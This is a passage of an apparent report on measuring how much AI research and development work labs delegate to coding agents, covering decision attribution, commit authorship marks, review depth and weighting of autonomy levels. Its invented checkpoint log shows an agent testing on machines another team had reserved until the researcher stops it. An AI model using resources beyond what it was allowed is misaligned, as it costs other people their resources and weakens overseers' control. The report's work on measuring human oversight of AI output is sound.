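Turns, actions and interruptions describe the structure of a session. To find out who made the decisions, Anthropic had a model read the content of the 400,000 sessions. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

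This analysis is the source of the averages Osmani cites, in which users made about 70% of planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of execution decisions. How much Claude did between messages varied with these shares. It took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

A laboratory should keep Claude's shares of planning and execution decisions separate, because the combined share depends on how many decisions of each kind the model lists. Suppose a session involves five planning decisions and fifteen execution decisions, divided in these average proportions. Claude then made 1.5 of the planning decisions and 12 of the execution decisions, or 68% of all twenty. If the model listed only the five most important execution decisions, Claude's share for the same session would be 55%.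 If it listed 45, down to the names of variables, the share would be 75%. The tie-breaking rules reduce this problem by counting only decisions that could have changed the result, which is a narrower standard than "meaningful".

Anthropic checked its classifiers against telemetry, the data that Claude Code records automatically, such as whether a session added or deleted lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions that a classifier had labeled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. This supports the labels for the kind of work, but it is weak evidence about who made the decisions, because the telemetry does not record whose idea a change was. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic notes that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to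 be definitive. A laboratory could get better evidence by asking researchers, on the day of the session, which decisions were theirs.

The study leaves out some of the most autonomous work. Anthropic excluded "headless" sessions, in which a user gives Claude Code a single prompt from the command line, and use through software development kits. Much of this is automated work done without a conversation with a user, and Anthropic says non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. An agent that restarts a laboratory's failed training run at night would be excluded, so a measure based only on interactive sessions could miss most level 5 work.

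### What staff believe they can delegate

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. These answers are now over a year old and predate several generations of models.

"Fully delegate" is also a stricter standard than level 4, which allows supervision and corrections. Anthropic notes that some respondents may have taken the phrase to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only light oversight. Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, asks about delegation twelve months ahead in bands of 20 percentage points, and the published result appears to use the same bands, so someone who could delegate nothing would give the same answer as someone who could delegate 19% of their work.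 The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong views on Claude may have been more likely to respond.

Staff also estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. This extra work included data dashboards, additional tests, documentation and exploratory experiments. Counting it can raise the delegated share. Suppose a team logs 100 hours of AI-assisted work, 27 of them on extra tasks, and delegates all of the extra work and 10 of the other 73 hours. It has delegated 37% of the logged work, but only 14% of the work it would have done anyway. The extra experiments may be valuable research, but AI did not take them over from people.

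Session logs also have the opposite gap, because they omit work that people do without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) raises both problems for estimates of time saved, and they apply equally to delegation. If a team delegates 40 of the 100 tasks in its logs but does another 100 by hand, the delegated share is 20%, not 40%. The laboratory has to get records of the missing tasks from another source, such as project trackers or short surveys.

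### Marks of authorship on commits

The signals so far come from sessions, which outsiders rarely see, but commits are easier to observe. By default, Claude Code adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) used this line to identify 90,321 commits on GitHub. A line like this is good evidence that an agent took part, but it doesn't show how much the agent did. It can appear whether the agent wrote the whole commit from a one-sentence request or a researcher dictated every function.

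Marks also undercount agent use. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, point out that Claude Code users can replace the line with any text and that Cursor, another coding tool, lets users turn its mark off. Visual Studio Code, a code editor, changed its default for naming GitHub's Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. Such changes could make AI use appear to rise or fall sharply within a month.

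Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognize agents' commits without the marks. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the marks and trained detectors on the result. About 6% of commits in the test data came from agents. The best detector had a precision of 0.332, so about two of every three commits it flagged were labeled human. Some of these may have been agents' commits that never had a mark, since any commit without a known mark was labeled human. But the detectors relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the message (a median of 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans), which are weak evidence of who wrote the code. The researchers recommend recording authorship when the commit is made. A laboratory can do this easily because it controls its own tools.

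Researchers who rely on marks of agent authorship have to choose which errors to accept. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of whether agents follow written instructions, analyzes only commits with strong signs of agent authorship. That is sensible for studying how agents behave, but a laboratory that measured delegation the same way would get a figure that was too low.

### Joining a session to the change it produced

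Rating a whole task requires both the session logs and the merged change. Sessions and merges often don't match one to one, because a session can lead to several commits and several sessions can contribute to the same commit. Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously attribute the committed lines for only 47.7% of their sessions. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent passed work to at least one subagent.

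Claude Code can automatically match session logs to merged code, according to Anthropic's documentation. When a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) merges, the software extracts the added lines and looks for sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it. It then compares the lines with Claude's output, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. It skips files generated by other software and doesn't credit Claude with code that a developer has changed by more than 20%. Anthropic calls the resulting figures deliberately conservative. That description is fair for the line counts, but a single matching line is enough to label a whole pull request as assisted, so the share of assisted pull requests can greatly overstate how much Claude did.

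Baumann and colleagues use a more exact method. They replay the agent's edits in order and tag each line as either the agent's or already present. They then compare the result with the commit to see which of the agent's lines survived and which the agent or a person later replaced. The method works only if the log is complete, and it can give wrong results when a person and an agent edit the same file at the same time.

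A laboratory can combine these methods with the rating rules as follows.

1. Give each task an identifier at the first request. Have the tools write it, along with a session identifier, into every log and commit, including commits that people make by hand.
2. Attach each subagent to the session that started it. Count its tool calls as the AI's work, and do not count the instructions it receives from another agent as human messages.
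3. When a change merges, collect every session with the same task identifier. If some identifiers are missing, search for sessions that edited the same files within Anthropic's time window. Keep those whose lines appear in the change, or whose messages show that they pursued the same outcome. Mark these matches as inferred.
4. Put all the messages, tool calls, waits and manual edits on one timeline, and replay the agent's edits. Ask the researcher about any new lines that no session produced, since she may have typed them or pasted them from a chatbot.
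5. If one merge contains two unrelated outcomes, split it into two tasks. If several sessions or merges pursue one outcome, combine them.
6. Rate the whole task once.
7. Keep sessions that led to no merge. Link them to the experiment, setting or written result they produced, or list them as abandoned.

The last step ensures that the measure includes failures and work that needs little code. *AgentLogs* (2026) shows that this is possible on a large scale. The dataset covers 635,886 sessions on GitHub's platform for cloud agents, links session logs to pull requests, and keeps sessions whatever their outcome.

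### One merge, two sessions and an edit by hand

The following invented log covers a single task. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training.

| Time | Actor | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Researcher, session A | Asks an agent to find out why training stops for four minutes at every checkpoint, and to shorten the delay. |
| 10:01–10:39 | Agent and two subagents | One subagent reads the storage logs and the other times each step of the save. The agent waits 25 minutes for a test run. |
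| 10:39 | Agent | Asks whether to save less often or save in the background. |
| 10:55 | Researcher | Chooses to save in the background. |
| 10:56–11:20 | Agent | Decides to copy the model into ordinary memory before saving it. Writes 240 lines and begins testing. |
| 11:20 | Researcher | Interrupts and tells the agent to stop using machines that another team has reserved. |
| 11:21–11:50 | Agent | Moves the tests and commits the code with a co-author mark. |
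| Tuesday 14:00 | Researcher, no session | Replaces 30 of the agent's lines with 30 of her own, so that a failed save stops the training run. |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Researcher, session B | Asks an agent to test the change and fix anything that breaks. |
| 09:01–10:11 | Agent | Chooses the tests and waits 40 minutes for a run. Finds that some checkpoints mix two training steps. Removes 10 of its earlier lines and adds 80. |
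| Thursday 11:00 | Colleague | Approves the change, which merges with 310 new lines. |

Session B has no task identifier because the researcher opened it separately, so the laboratory finds it through the files it edited. The same search also finds a colleague's session from nine days earlier. The laboratory excludes that session because it edited one of the files for another purpose and none of its lines are in the change. Sessions A and B had the same intended outcome, so they belong to one task.

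Of the 310 merged lines, 200 come from session A, 80 from session B and 30 from the researcher, so AI wrote 90% of the code. Six decisions could have changed the result. The agent decided how to look for the cause, how to copy the model, what to test and how to fix the mixed checkpoints. The researcher decided to save in the background and to stop the run after a failed save. The original request left the steps open and AI made four of the six decisions, so the task is level 4.

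The two interventions were the order to leave the reserved machines, which doesn't count as a decision about the result, and Tuesday's rewrite, which corrected the agent's code before the task was finished. Choosing between the agent's two proposals was a decision but not an intervention, because it didn't correct anything.

The agents made 160 tool calls in response to four human messages, an average of 40 per message. If the laboratory had mistaken the instructions to the two subagents for human messages, the average would have been 27. The longest turn lasted 70 minutes, but the agent was active for only 30 of them.

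If the laboratory had rated each session separately, it would have counted one task as two and missed Tuesday's rewrite. Session B would also have looked more autonomous than the whole task. It contains one request, no interventions and no human decisions about the steps, so a rater might have given it level 5.

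## Measuring how closely people review the results

The log of the checkpoint task ends with a colleague's approval, which doesn't show how closely she read the 310 new lines. The task is level 4 however closely she read them, because the level depends on who made the decisions during the work. Review depth, meaning how closely a human examined the output before it was accepted, therefore needs its own measure.

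The table below gives an invented example for each combination of autonomy and review depth.

| | Close review | Light review |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted work (levels 1 to 3) | A researcher writes a new loss function with inline suggestions. A colleague checks every line against the mathematics. | A researcher asks a chatbot for three lines that change how an evaluation rounds its scores. She pastes them in and merges them, and nobody reads them. |
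| Delegated work (levels 4 and 5) | An agent works alone overnight on a faster way to load training data. The next day, two engineers read every line and repeat the timing tests. | An agent finds and fixes a fault in the code that filters training data. Another AI system reviews the fix, and a researcher approves it without opening it. |

A laboratory relies on AI most when delegated work gets only light review, because no person is likely to notice a mistake. But three unread lines from a chatbot can do as much damage as a mistake in delegated work if they distort every score the team uses. Approving an agent's actions during a session doesn't count as reviewing the result.

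### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers began using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each developer's monthly output after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

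The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a factor of 1.46, because some of the rise was common to the whole company. By the end of this period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

The usual signs of quality barely changed. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

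The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from 19% to 84%.

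The total amount of careful reviewing by people at the company still increased. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with a human reviewer's comment rose from about 39 to 65, but the number without one rose from about 61 to 245.

This was one company with a public target, and it was not an AI laboratory. The review figures are also company-wide trends with no comparison group, unlike the estimate for output. Still, they show how much review can change while merge and revert rates stay almost the same.

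### Six measures and their weaknesses

Reviewer minutes per changed line comes closest to measuring depth of review directly. When Meta (2022) set out to speed up code review, it tracked a related measure, "Eyeball Time" (the total time reviewers spent looking at a change), to guard against rubber-stamping. Such measures overstate attention when a reviewer leaves the page open during a break. Dividing by lines also assumes that every line needs equal attention. Two minutes may be plenty for 400 lines in which an agent renamed a variable, but a single line that sets the learning rate of a large training run may need longer.

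Comments and requested changes are easier to count, but many have little to do with evaluating the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub repositories. About 28% of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error. The paper's category for human review also includes "lgtm" (looks good to me), because annotators often disagreed about which comments had substance. A maintainer can also read a change carefully and approve it without writing anything.

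The number of review rounds is also ambiguous, because more rounds could mean that reviewers read more closely or that the code was worse. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but about 9% more human comments on AI-authored changes.

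The time from opening a pull request to merging it includes waiting as well as reading. At the company He and colleagues studied, the 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. But for pull requests with a human reviewer's comment, it was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume. The company-wide figure fell because fewer pull requests went through careful review. DX's *What are code reviews even for* describes, by contrast, a backlog at Meta, where some groups have thousands of changes waiting and the share reviewed within 24 hours is falling. Merge times would rise there even if reviewers spent less time on each change.

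A company could report the share of changes with any AI review instead of the share that only an AI reviewer approved, which can be much smaller. In the study by He and colleagues, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests and humans reviewed 68%, so AI was the only reviewer for between 16% and 32%. If a laboratory required human approval for every change, the share approved only by AI would drop to zero, even if people approved changes without reading them. This share also leaves out changes that nobody reviewed. In the sample from Duma and colleagues, agents alone reviewed 23% of pull requests, while 61% had no recorded review.

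Reverts happen only when someone notices a problem after the fact. Engineers quickly reverse a change that crashes a service, but they may never reverse one that makes an evaluation score slightly too high, because the score looks plausible. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same author within 7 or 14 days of an AI-authored change. Such fixes were more common, but new features were also more common by almost the same amount. They call this result suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code.

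### When tests or an AI reviewer replace reading

A reviewer with a long queue may approve a change because it passes its tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows how much tests could miss at the time. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, and three of those four had no major fault in their core function, but none of the four included adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

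That result came from a small sample and an old model. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. After adjusting for inconsistency between reviewers, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now a year old. Many at Anthropic believe that Claude's code has since become roughly as good as human code there, so the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge may be smaller today.

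METR's adjustment for inconsistency was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes it gave them, all of which the projects had already merged. A laboratory therefore can't tell how closely people review AI code from how often they reject it, unless it also knows how often they would reject human code.

An AI reviewer can find problems that tests miss. Anthropic found in a retrospective test that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer but weak evidence for replacing human ones. All the bugs in the sample had reached production, so it can't show how many of the bugs that people caught first the AI reviewer would have missed. Anthropic also gives no rate of false alarms, which matters because people have to spend time on each one.

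Anthropic expects that once AI code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. Review would then be most of what people contribute to coding, so a laboratory that didn't measure how closely they review code would know little about their role.

### Does little review mean high automation?

A lack of human review is arguably a sign of automation. Checking results is part of research, so people who stop doing it have either handed the task to AI or dropped it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined as the share of AI-authored changes rose.

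But people may also review lightly because little is at stake. According to *RADAR*, a third-party explanation of a Meta paper, the company automatically approves changes that pass fixed rules, a risk-score check and an AI review. The system has handled more than 535,000 changes, which were reverted at one-thirteenth the rate of normal changes and caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. These low rates suggest that a company can stop reviewing many changes by hand without much harm, but they don't prove that automatic approval is as good as human review, because the system accepts only the safest changes.

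Light review is also common for code that humans write. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in the review of 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. A laboratory with the same habits that measured automation by lack of review would appear highly automated even if people wrote all its code.

Another possible reason is that reviewers have justifiably learned to trust AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. The survey measured attitudes rather than behavior, but He and colleagues found a similar pattern in company records. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer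 from first human review to merge and were about as likely to receive a human review. If growing trust in AI had caused the decline in review, AI-authored changes should have received less review than other changes. Overload is a more likely cause, since each reviewer had twice as much to handle.

Light review alone is therefore poor evidence of automation. A laboratory could test whether light review was justified by mixing a random sample of lightly reviewed changes with closely reviewed changes of similar importance. Two experienced people would then read each change without knowing how closely it had been reviewed. If they found serious faults equally often in both groups, the lighter review probably did little harm.

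### Recording review by the consequence of the change

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review depth as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may merge without human review. A laboratory can do this only if it records how much damage each change could cause, and three classes of potential damage are enough to start with.

| Consequence | What a mistake could do | Examples | Minimum human review |
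|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Waste a little time | A script for plots, an internal dashboard | None, apart from random checks |
| Medium | Make a research result wrong | Code that scores an evaluation, a data filter for one experiment | One person reads the whole change |
| High | Damage the next model or weaken control over AI systems | Shared training code, safety evaluations, agents' permissions | One person reads the whole change and another tests it independently |

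The laboratory's tools should assign the class before review begins, based on the systems the change affects and not on its size. Neither the agent nor the person who requested the work should be able to lower the class to get through a queue faster.

The reviewer then records one of five depths:

- none: no human opened the change
- nominal: a human approved it without reading it
- partial: a human read some of the code, a summary or the test results
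- full: a human read the whole change
- verified: a human read the whole change and checked it independently, for instance by repeating an experiment

The tools can check this answer against the number of minutes the reviewer spent actively viewing the changes and the share of changed lines that appeared on her screen. If she reports fully reviewing 310 lines but only 60 of them appeared, the laboratory should record a partial review. It should record AI reviews in a separate field, because they don't change how closely a human looked.

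Reading should count toward a full review only if it covers the final version. In the checkpoint task, the researcher read at least some of the agent's code on Tuesday, when she replaced 30 lines. On Wednesday an agent removed 10 lines and added 80. If the colleague approved the result on Thursday without opening it, the review was partial at best. The change belongs in the high class because every training run that uses the shared code depends on its checkpoints.

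A laboratory should report review depth separately for each class of change, since an overall figure can hide a serious decline. Suppose it merges 200 delegated changes a month, 175 of low consequence and 25 of high consequence. In March, people fully read 40 of the low-consequence changes and 20 of the high-consequence ones. In April, they fully read 55 low-consequence changes and 5 high-consequence ones. The overall share fully read is 30% in both months, but the share for high-consequence changes fell from 80% to 20%.

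## Combining the ratings into one number

A laboratory that has rated its work and recorded how closely people reviewed it has a table of thousands of tasks. To see whether delegation is growing, it has to combine the autonomy levels in that table into one number, or a few. It must choose a unit, decide which work to include, and decide how much more a level 4 task should count than a level 2 task. Any of these choices can reverse the measured trend.

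### Lines, tokens, sessions, tasks or hours

Suppose a research team does 20 tasks with AI in one week, 16 of them assisted and 4 delegated. The table below gives invented figures for the same week in five units. Human-time equivalent means the hours a skilled person would need to do the tasks without AI.

| Unit | Assisted work | Delegated work | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 45 | 5 | 10% |
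| Tasks | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Human-time equivalent | 70 hours | 30 hours | 30% |
| Merged lines | 1,800 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Tokens | 4 million | 96 million | 96% |

Weighting by tokens favors long agent runs because the model processes the whole session again before each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens in a 10-step session and about 5 million, roughly 92 times as many, in a 100-step session. An agent that works for an hour without making progress also adds more to the count than one that finds the answer immediately.

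Counting lines gives too much weight to boilerplate, the standard text that a program needs but that takes little thought to write. If 1,000 of the 1,200 delegated lines were boilerplate for a set of tests, excluding them would lower the delegated share from 40% to 10%. Counting lines also gives almost no weight to work like debugging Anthropic's crashing training jobs.

The number of sessions or tasks depends on how people divide their work. A researcher may open five chats to write one small function, and a team can turn one delegated project into ten delegated tasks by writing ten requests. Dividing the work doesn't change its human-time equivalent, since a 30-hour project split into ten parts is still 30 hours of work.

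The choice of unit also changes the combined share in larger published datasets. Appel and colleagues sampled about a million Claude.ai conversations and about a million API records, and classified 45% of the conversations and about 75% of the records as automation. If every conversation and record counts equally, the combined share is 60%. But Claude estimated that a person would need 3.1 hours to do the work in the average conversation and only 1.7 hours for the average API record. Weighting by those hours lowers the combined share to about 56%, assuming that within each sample, automated requests would take a person as long as the others.

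Counting hours of agent activity gives a much higher figure. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that an Anthropic study found that by August 2026 agents in the company's research organizations worked 19 hours for every hour their human colleagues worked, so AI did 95% of the work measured in hours. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the following month Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. The two figures can both be true because one researcher can run many agents at once, and agent hours go up if the agents are slow.

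Human-time equivalent is the best unit for measuring delegation, even though someone has to estimate it. The estimate should cover the whole task, including the parts a human did, because the weight for the autonomy level already discounts the human's part. A laboratory that counted only the hours AI replaced and then applied the weight would subtract the human's part twice.

### Dividing by all research or only by work that AI touched

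The shares in the table, like session logs, leave out work done without AI. Including that work can lower the delegated share and can also reverse the trend.

Suppose a laboratory does 1,000 hours of research in each of two quarters. In the first, AI is involved in 400 hours, and staff delegate 100 of them. In the second, AI is involved in 900 hours, and staff delegate 180 of them. Delegation fell from 25% to 20% of the work involving AI, but rose from 10% to 18% of all research. The first share fell because assisted work grew faster than delegated work, as staff began to use AI for small parts of tasks they had previously done by hand.

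To measure research automation, a laboratory should therefore divide by all research, counting unaided work as level 0. Dividing only by research that used AI is still useful for studying how people use AI once they have decided to use it.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) use the broader denominator for whole occupations. They average over all the tasks in a job, weighting each by the fraction of working time it takes and counting tasks that rarely appear in Claude's usage data as zero. They find that Claude covers 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, although language models could in theory speed up 94%. Most of this gap would have disappeared if they had averaged only over tasks that people bring to Claude.

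Money is another possible denominator. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of AI research and development spending, the fraction that goes to things like computing equipment rather than people. This measure covers all research and requires no judgment about autonomy, but a company that trained a much larger model with the same staff would also raise its capital share, without delegating anything new. The measure would work better if the company could separate the computing that agents use from the computing that training runs use.

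### Three ways to summarize the levels

Let x_i be the amount of work in task i, in hours of human-time equivalent, and let w_i be the weight for that task's autonomy level. The symbol Σ means a sum over all tasks. A laboratory can then calculate:

- the weighted total, Σ w_i x_i
- the weighted mean, Σ w_i x_i / Σ x_i
- the share at or above a level, which is the sum of x_i for tasks at that level or higher, divided by Σ x_i

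If every weight is 1, the weighted total is the raw volume. With other weights, it can still grow when a laboratory does more work of the same kind. The weighted mean and the share depend only on the mix of levels. The share is the weighted mean with a weight of 0 below the chosen level and 1 from that level up.

Epoch AI defines its autonomy levels in words, from "not used" to "autonomous", and the numbers 0 to 5 only put them in order. Level 4 involves more autonomy than level 2, but there is no reason to think it involves exactly twice as much, so the weights for averaging the ratings have to come from somewhere else.

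Averaging the level numbers assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Appel and colleagues, for example, report an average autonomy of 3.4 out of 5 on Claude.ai. Averaging may be good enough for comparing large groups of conversations, but it can hide important differences. Suppose one team does all its work at level 3, and another does half at level 1 and half at level 5. Both average 3, but the first team delegates nothing, while the second lets AI do half its work with little or no human involvement.

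### The same three months with different weights

Suppose a laboratory sorts its AI work into inline suggestions, chat-assisted work and delegated work. The table gives invented figures for three months, in hours of human-time equivalent. It compares two sets of weights that both increase with autonomy.

| | Month A | Month B | Month C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions | 600 | 450 | 1,400 |
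| Chat-assisted work | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Delegated work | 100 | 250 | 50 |
| Raw volume | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Weighted total, with weights 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 | 270 | 390 | 245 |
| Weighted total, with weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 | 450 | 540 | 555 |
| Weighted mean, with weights 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Weighted mean, with weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Delegated share | 10% | 25% | 3.1% |

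From month A to month B, raw volume stays at 1,000 hours while the delegated share rises from 10% to 25%. Both weighted totals and both weighted means rise too, so the choice of weights affects only the size of the increase.

Month C is harder to interpret. Raw volume is 60% higher than in month A, but people delegated half as much. The total falls by 9% with the first set of weights but rises by 23% with the second, which counts each of the 800 extra hours of inline work as 0.3 instead of 0.1.

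A much smaller change is enough to reverse the trend. If the laboratory kept the first set but raised the weight for inline suggestions from 0.10 to 0.15, the total would be 300 in month A and 315 in month C. Few people could say with confidence whether inline suggestions deserve a weight of 0.10 or 0.15, so this laboratory shouldn't use a weighted total to decide whether delegation rose between those months.

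### When the choice of weights does not matter

A laboratory can check whether a trend depends on the weights by comparing the share of work at or above each level between months. In month A, 40% of the work was at the chat level or above and 10% was delegated. In month B, the shares were 55% and 25%. Because month B's share is at least as high at every level, any weights that increase with autonomy will give it at least as high a weighted mean. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

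To see why, start by giving all work the weight for inline suggestions. Work at the chat level or above then earns an extra amount, and delegated work earns a further extra amount on top. If w1, w2 and w3 are the weights for the three levels, S2 is the share at the chat level or above and S3 is the delegated share, then:

weighted mean = w1 + (w2 − w1) × S2 + (w3 − w2) × S3

For month A and the first set of weights, this gives 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.27, as in the table. The weights increase with autonomy, so neither of the differences in parentheses is negative, and raising S2 or S3 cannot lower the mean. The same argument works for Epoch AI's six levels, with one term for each step.

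Month C has lower shares than month A at both levels, 12.5% and 3.1%, so its weighted mean is lower under any weights that increase with the level. The weighted totals could still move in opposite directions because each total is the mean multiplied by raw volume, which grew by 60%. With the second set of weights, the mean fell by only 23%, so the total rose.

A similar test works for totals, using hours instead of shares. Month B has as many hours of AI work as month A, more hours at the chat level or above (550 against 400) and more delegated hours (250 against 100). Its weighted total is therefore at least as high as month A's under any non-negative weights that increase with the level. Month C has more hours overall than month A but fewer at the two higher levels, so which of them has the higher total depends on the weights.

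The choice of weights can also change which month has the higher mean when a laboratory's work moves toward both ends of the scale. Suppose that in month D the laboratory does 700 hours of inline work, 100 of chat-assisted work and 200 of delegated work. The delegated share is 20%, compared with 10% in month A, but the share at the chat level or above is 30%, compared with 40%. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, month D has the higher mean, 0.29 against 0.27. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, month A has the higher mean, 0.39 against 0.33. With weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, both means are 0.45.

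The result depends on whether the step from inline suggestions to chat adds more to the weight than the step from chat to delegation. When the shares move in opposite directions like this, a laboratory should report the shares instead of an average, since the average would only reflect which step the laboratory chose to weight more heavily.

### What could justify the weights

Massenkoff and McCrory's labor market study for Anthropic sets a precedent by giving fully automated use a weight of 1 and use that augments a person's work a weight of 0.5. The study also draws on a score by Eloundou and colleagues that is 1 for tasks a language model alone could make at least twice as fast, 0.5 for tasks where that speedup would also require extra software, and 0 for the rest. Such measures commonly use 0.5 for the middle category because it is simple.

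Their measure did pass one external check. For every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth projection for an occupation is 0.6 points lower. The score by Eloundou and colleagues alone shows no such correlation. This suggests that usage data add information, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is the right weight, because the measure differs from the score in several ways.

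Giving assisted work half weight may suit a study of jobs, since employers may need fewer people even when AI only assists them, but it is a poor way to measure delegation. It gives totals of 550, 625 and 825 for the three months, so the total is 50% higher in month C than in month A, although people delegated half as much.

A laboratory could weight each task by the share of human time saved. If a task would take ten hours without AI and takes a person four hours with it, the weight is 0.6. In data from Appel and colleagues, Claude estimated that the average Claude.ai conversation took 15 minutes of a person's time instead of 3.1 hours, a saving of 92%, and the average API request took 5 minutes instead of 1.7 hours, a saving of 95%. If a laboratory's own figures were similar, assisted and delegated work would have nearly the same weight, and the weighted total would behave almost like raw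 volume.

Allowing for failure makes the problem worse. Anthropic (2026) multiplied the time saved on each task by the probability of success. This lowered its estimate of how much AI could add to annual US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API requests. With this adjustment, the weight would be about 0.6 for Claude.ai and just under 0.5 for the API, so API use, which is more automated, would count for less. Time saved is worth measuring, but it is a different quantity from delegation.

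A laboratory could weight the levels by interventions avoided, giving more weight to those at which people seldom correct the agent. This is closer to the idea of autonomy and can separate level 4 from level 5, but it doesn't work for inline suggestions, where there is no agent to correct. People also intervene less when they stop paying attention.

AI's share of the decisions that could have changed the result is a better basis for the weights. Raters already list these decisions to tell level 3 from level 4. In the task with the two-page brief, AI made one of five, or 20%. In the checkpoint task, it made four of six, or 67%. Suppose that in a large sample of rated tasks, AI made 10% of the decisions in inline work, 40% in chat-assisted work and 90% in delegated work. The weights would then be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the weighted mean would estimate the share of decisions that AI made, with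 longer tasks counting for more. Raters will sometimes disagree about what counts as a decision, but they can check the weights against the records. The laboratory should keep the weights fixed for a set period so that the index doesn't change when the mix of levels hasn't.

Risk depends on the possible consequences and the review depth as well as the autonomy level. A warning figure based on risk would need weights that combine all three, and those weights might not increase with the autonomy level. If they didn't, the dominance result would no longer hold. It is simpler to report high-consequence delegated work in its own row, next to how much of it people fully reviewed.

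### Errors in human-time estimates

Nobody knows exactly how long a task would have taken a person who never did it. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the shares and weighted means stay the same and only the totals are wrong. Errors that differ between assisted and delegated work matter more because they change the shares. In month B, the delegated share is 25%, but it would be 33% if the delegated tasks would really have taken people 50% longer, and 18% if they would have taken a third less time.

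Appel and colleagues report that Claude's time estimates correlate with the time people actually spent on software engineering tasks. This is encouraging, but estimates can correlate well with actual times and still be twice as long. A laboratory could check for such errors by picking a few tasks at random before work begins and timing people as they do them without AI. That would be expensive, since the tasks most worth checking are the long ones, but even twenty or thirty tasks would give some idea of the error.

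The time estimate also depends on who is assumed to do the work. For 18% of software requests, Claude judged that the user could not have done the work alone. Someone who has never worked on storage systems might need two weeks for the checkpoint task, while a specialist might need two days. The laboratory should always estimate the time for someone who regularly does that kind of work.

Changing the model that makes the estimates can create a false trend. Appel and colleagues switched to a newer Claude model for classifying conversations, and they note that different models can classify the same data differently, though usually not by much. A laboratory can separate a change in the work from a change in the estimates by having the old and new models rate the same sample of tasks.

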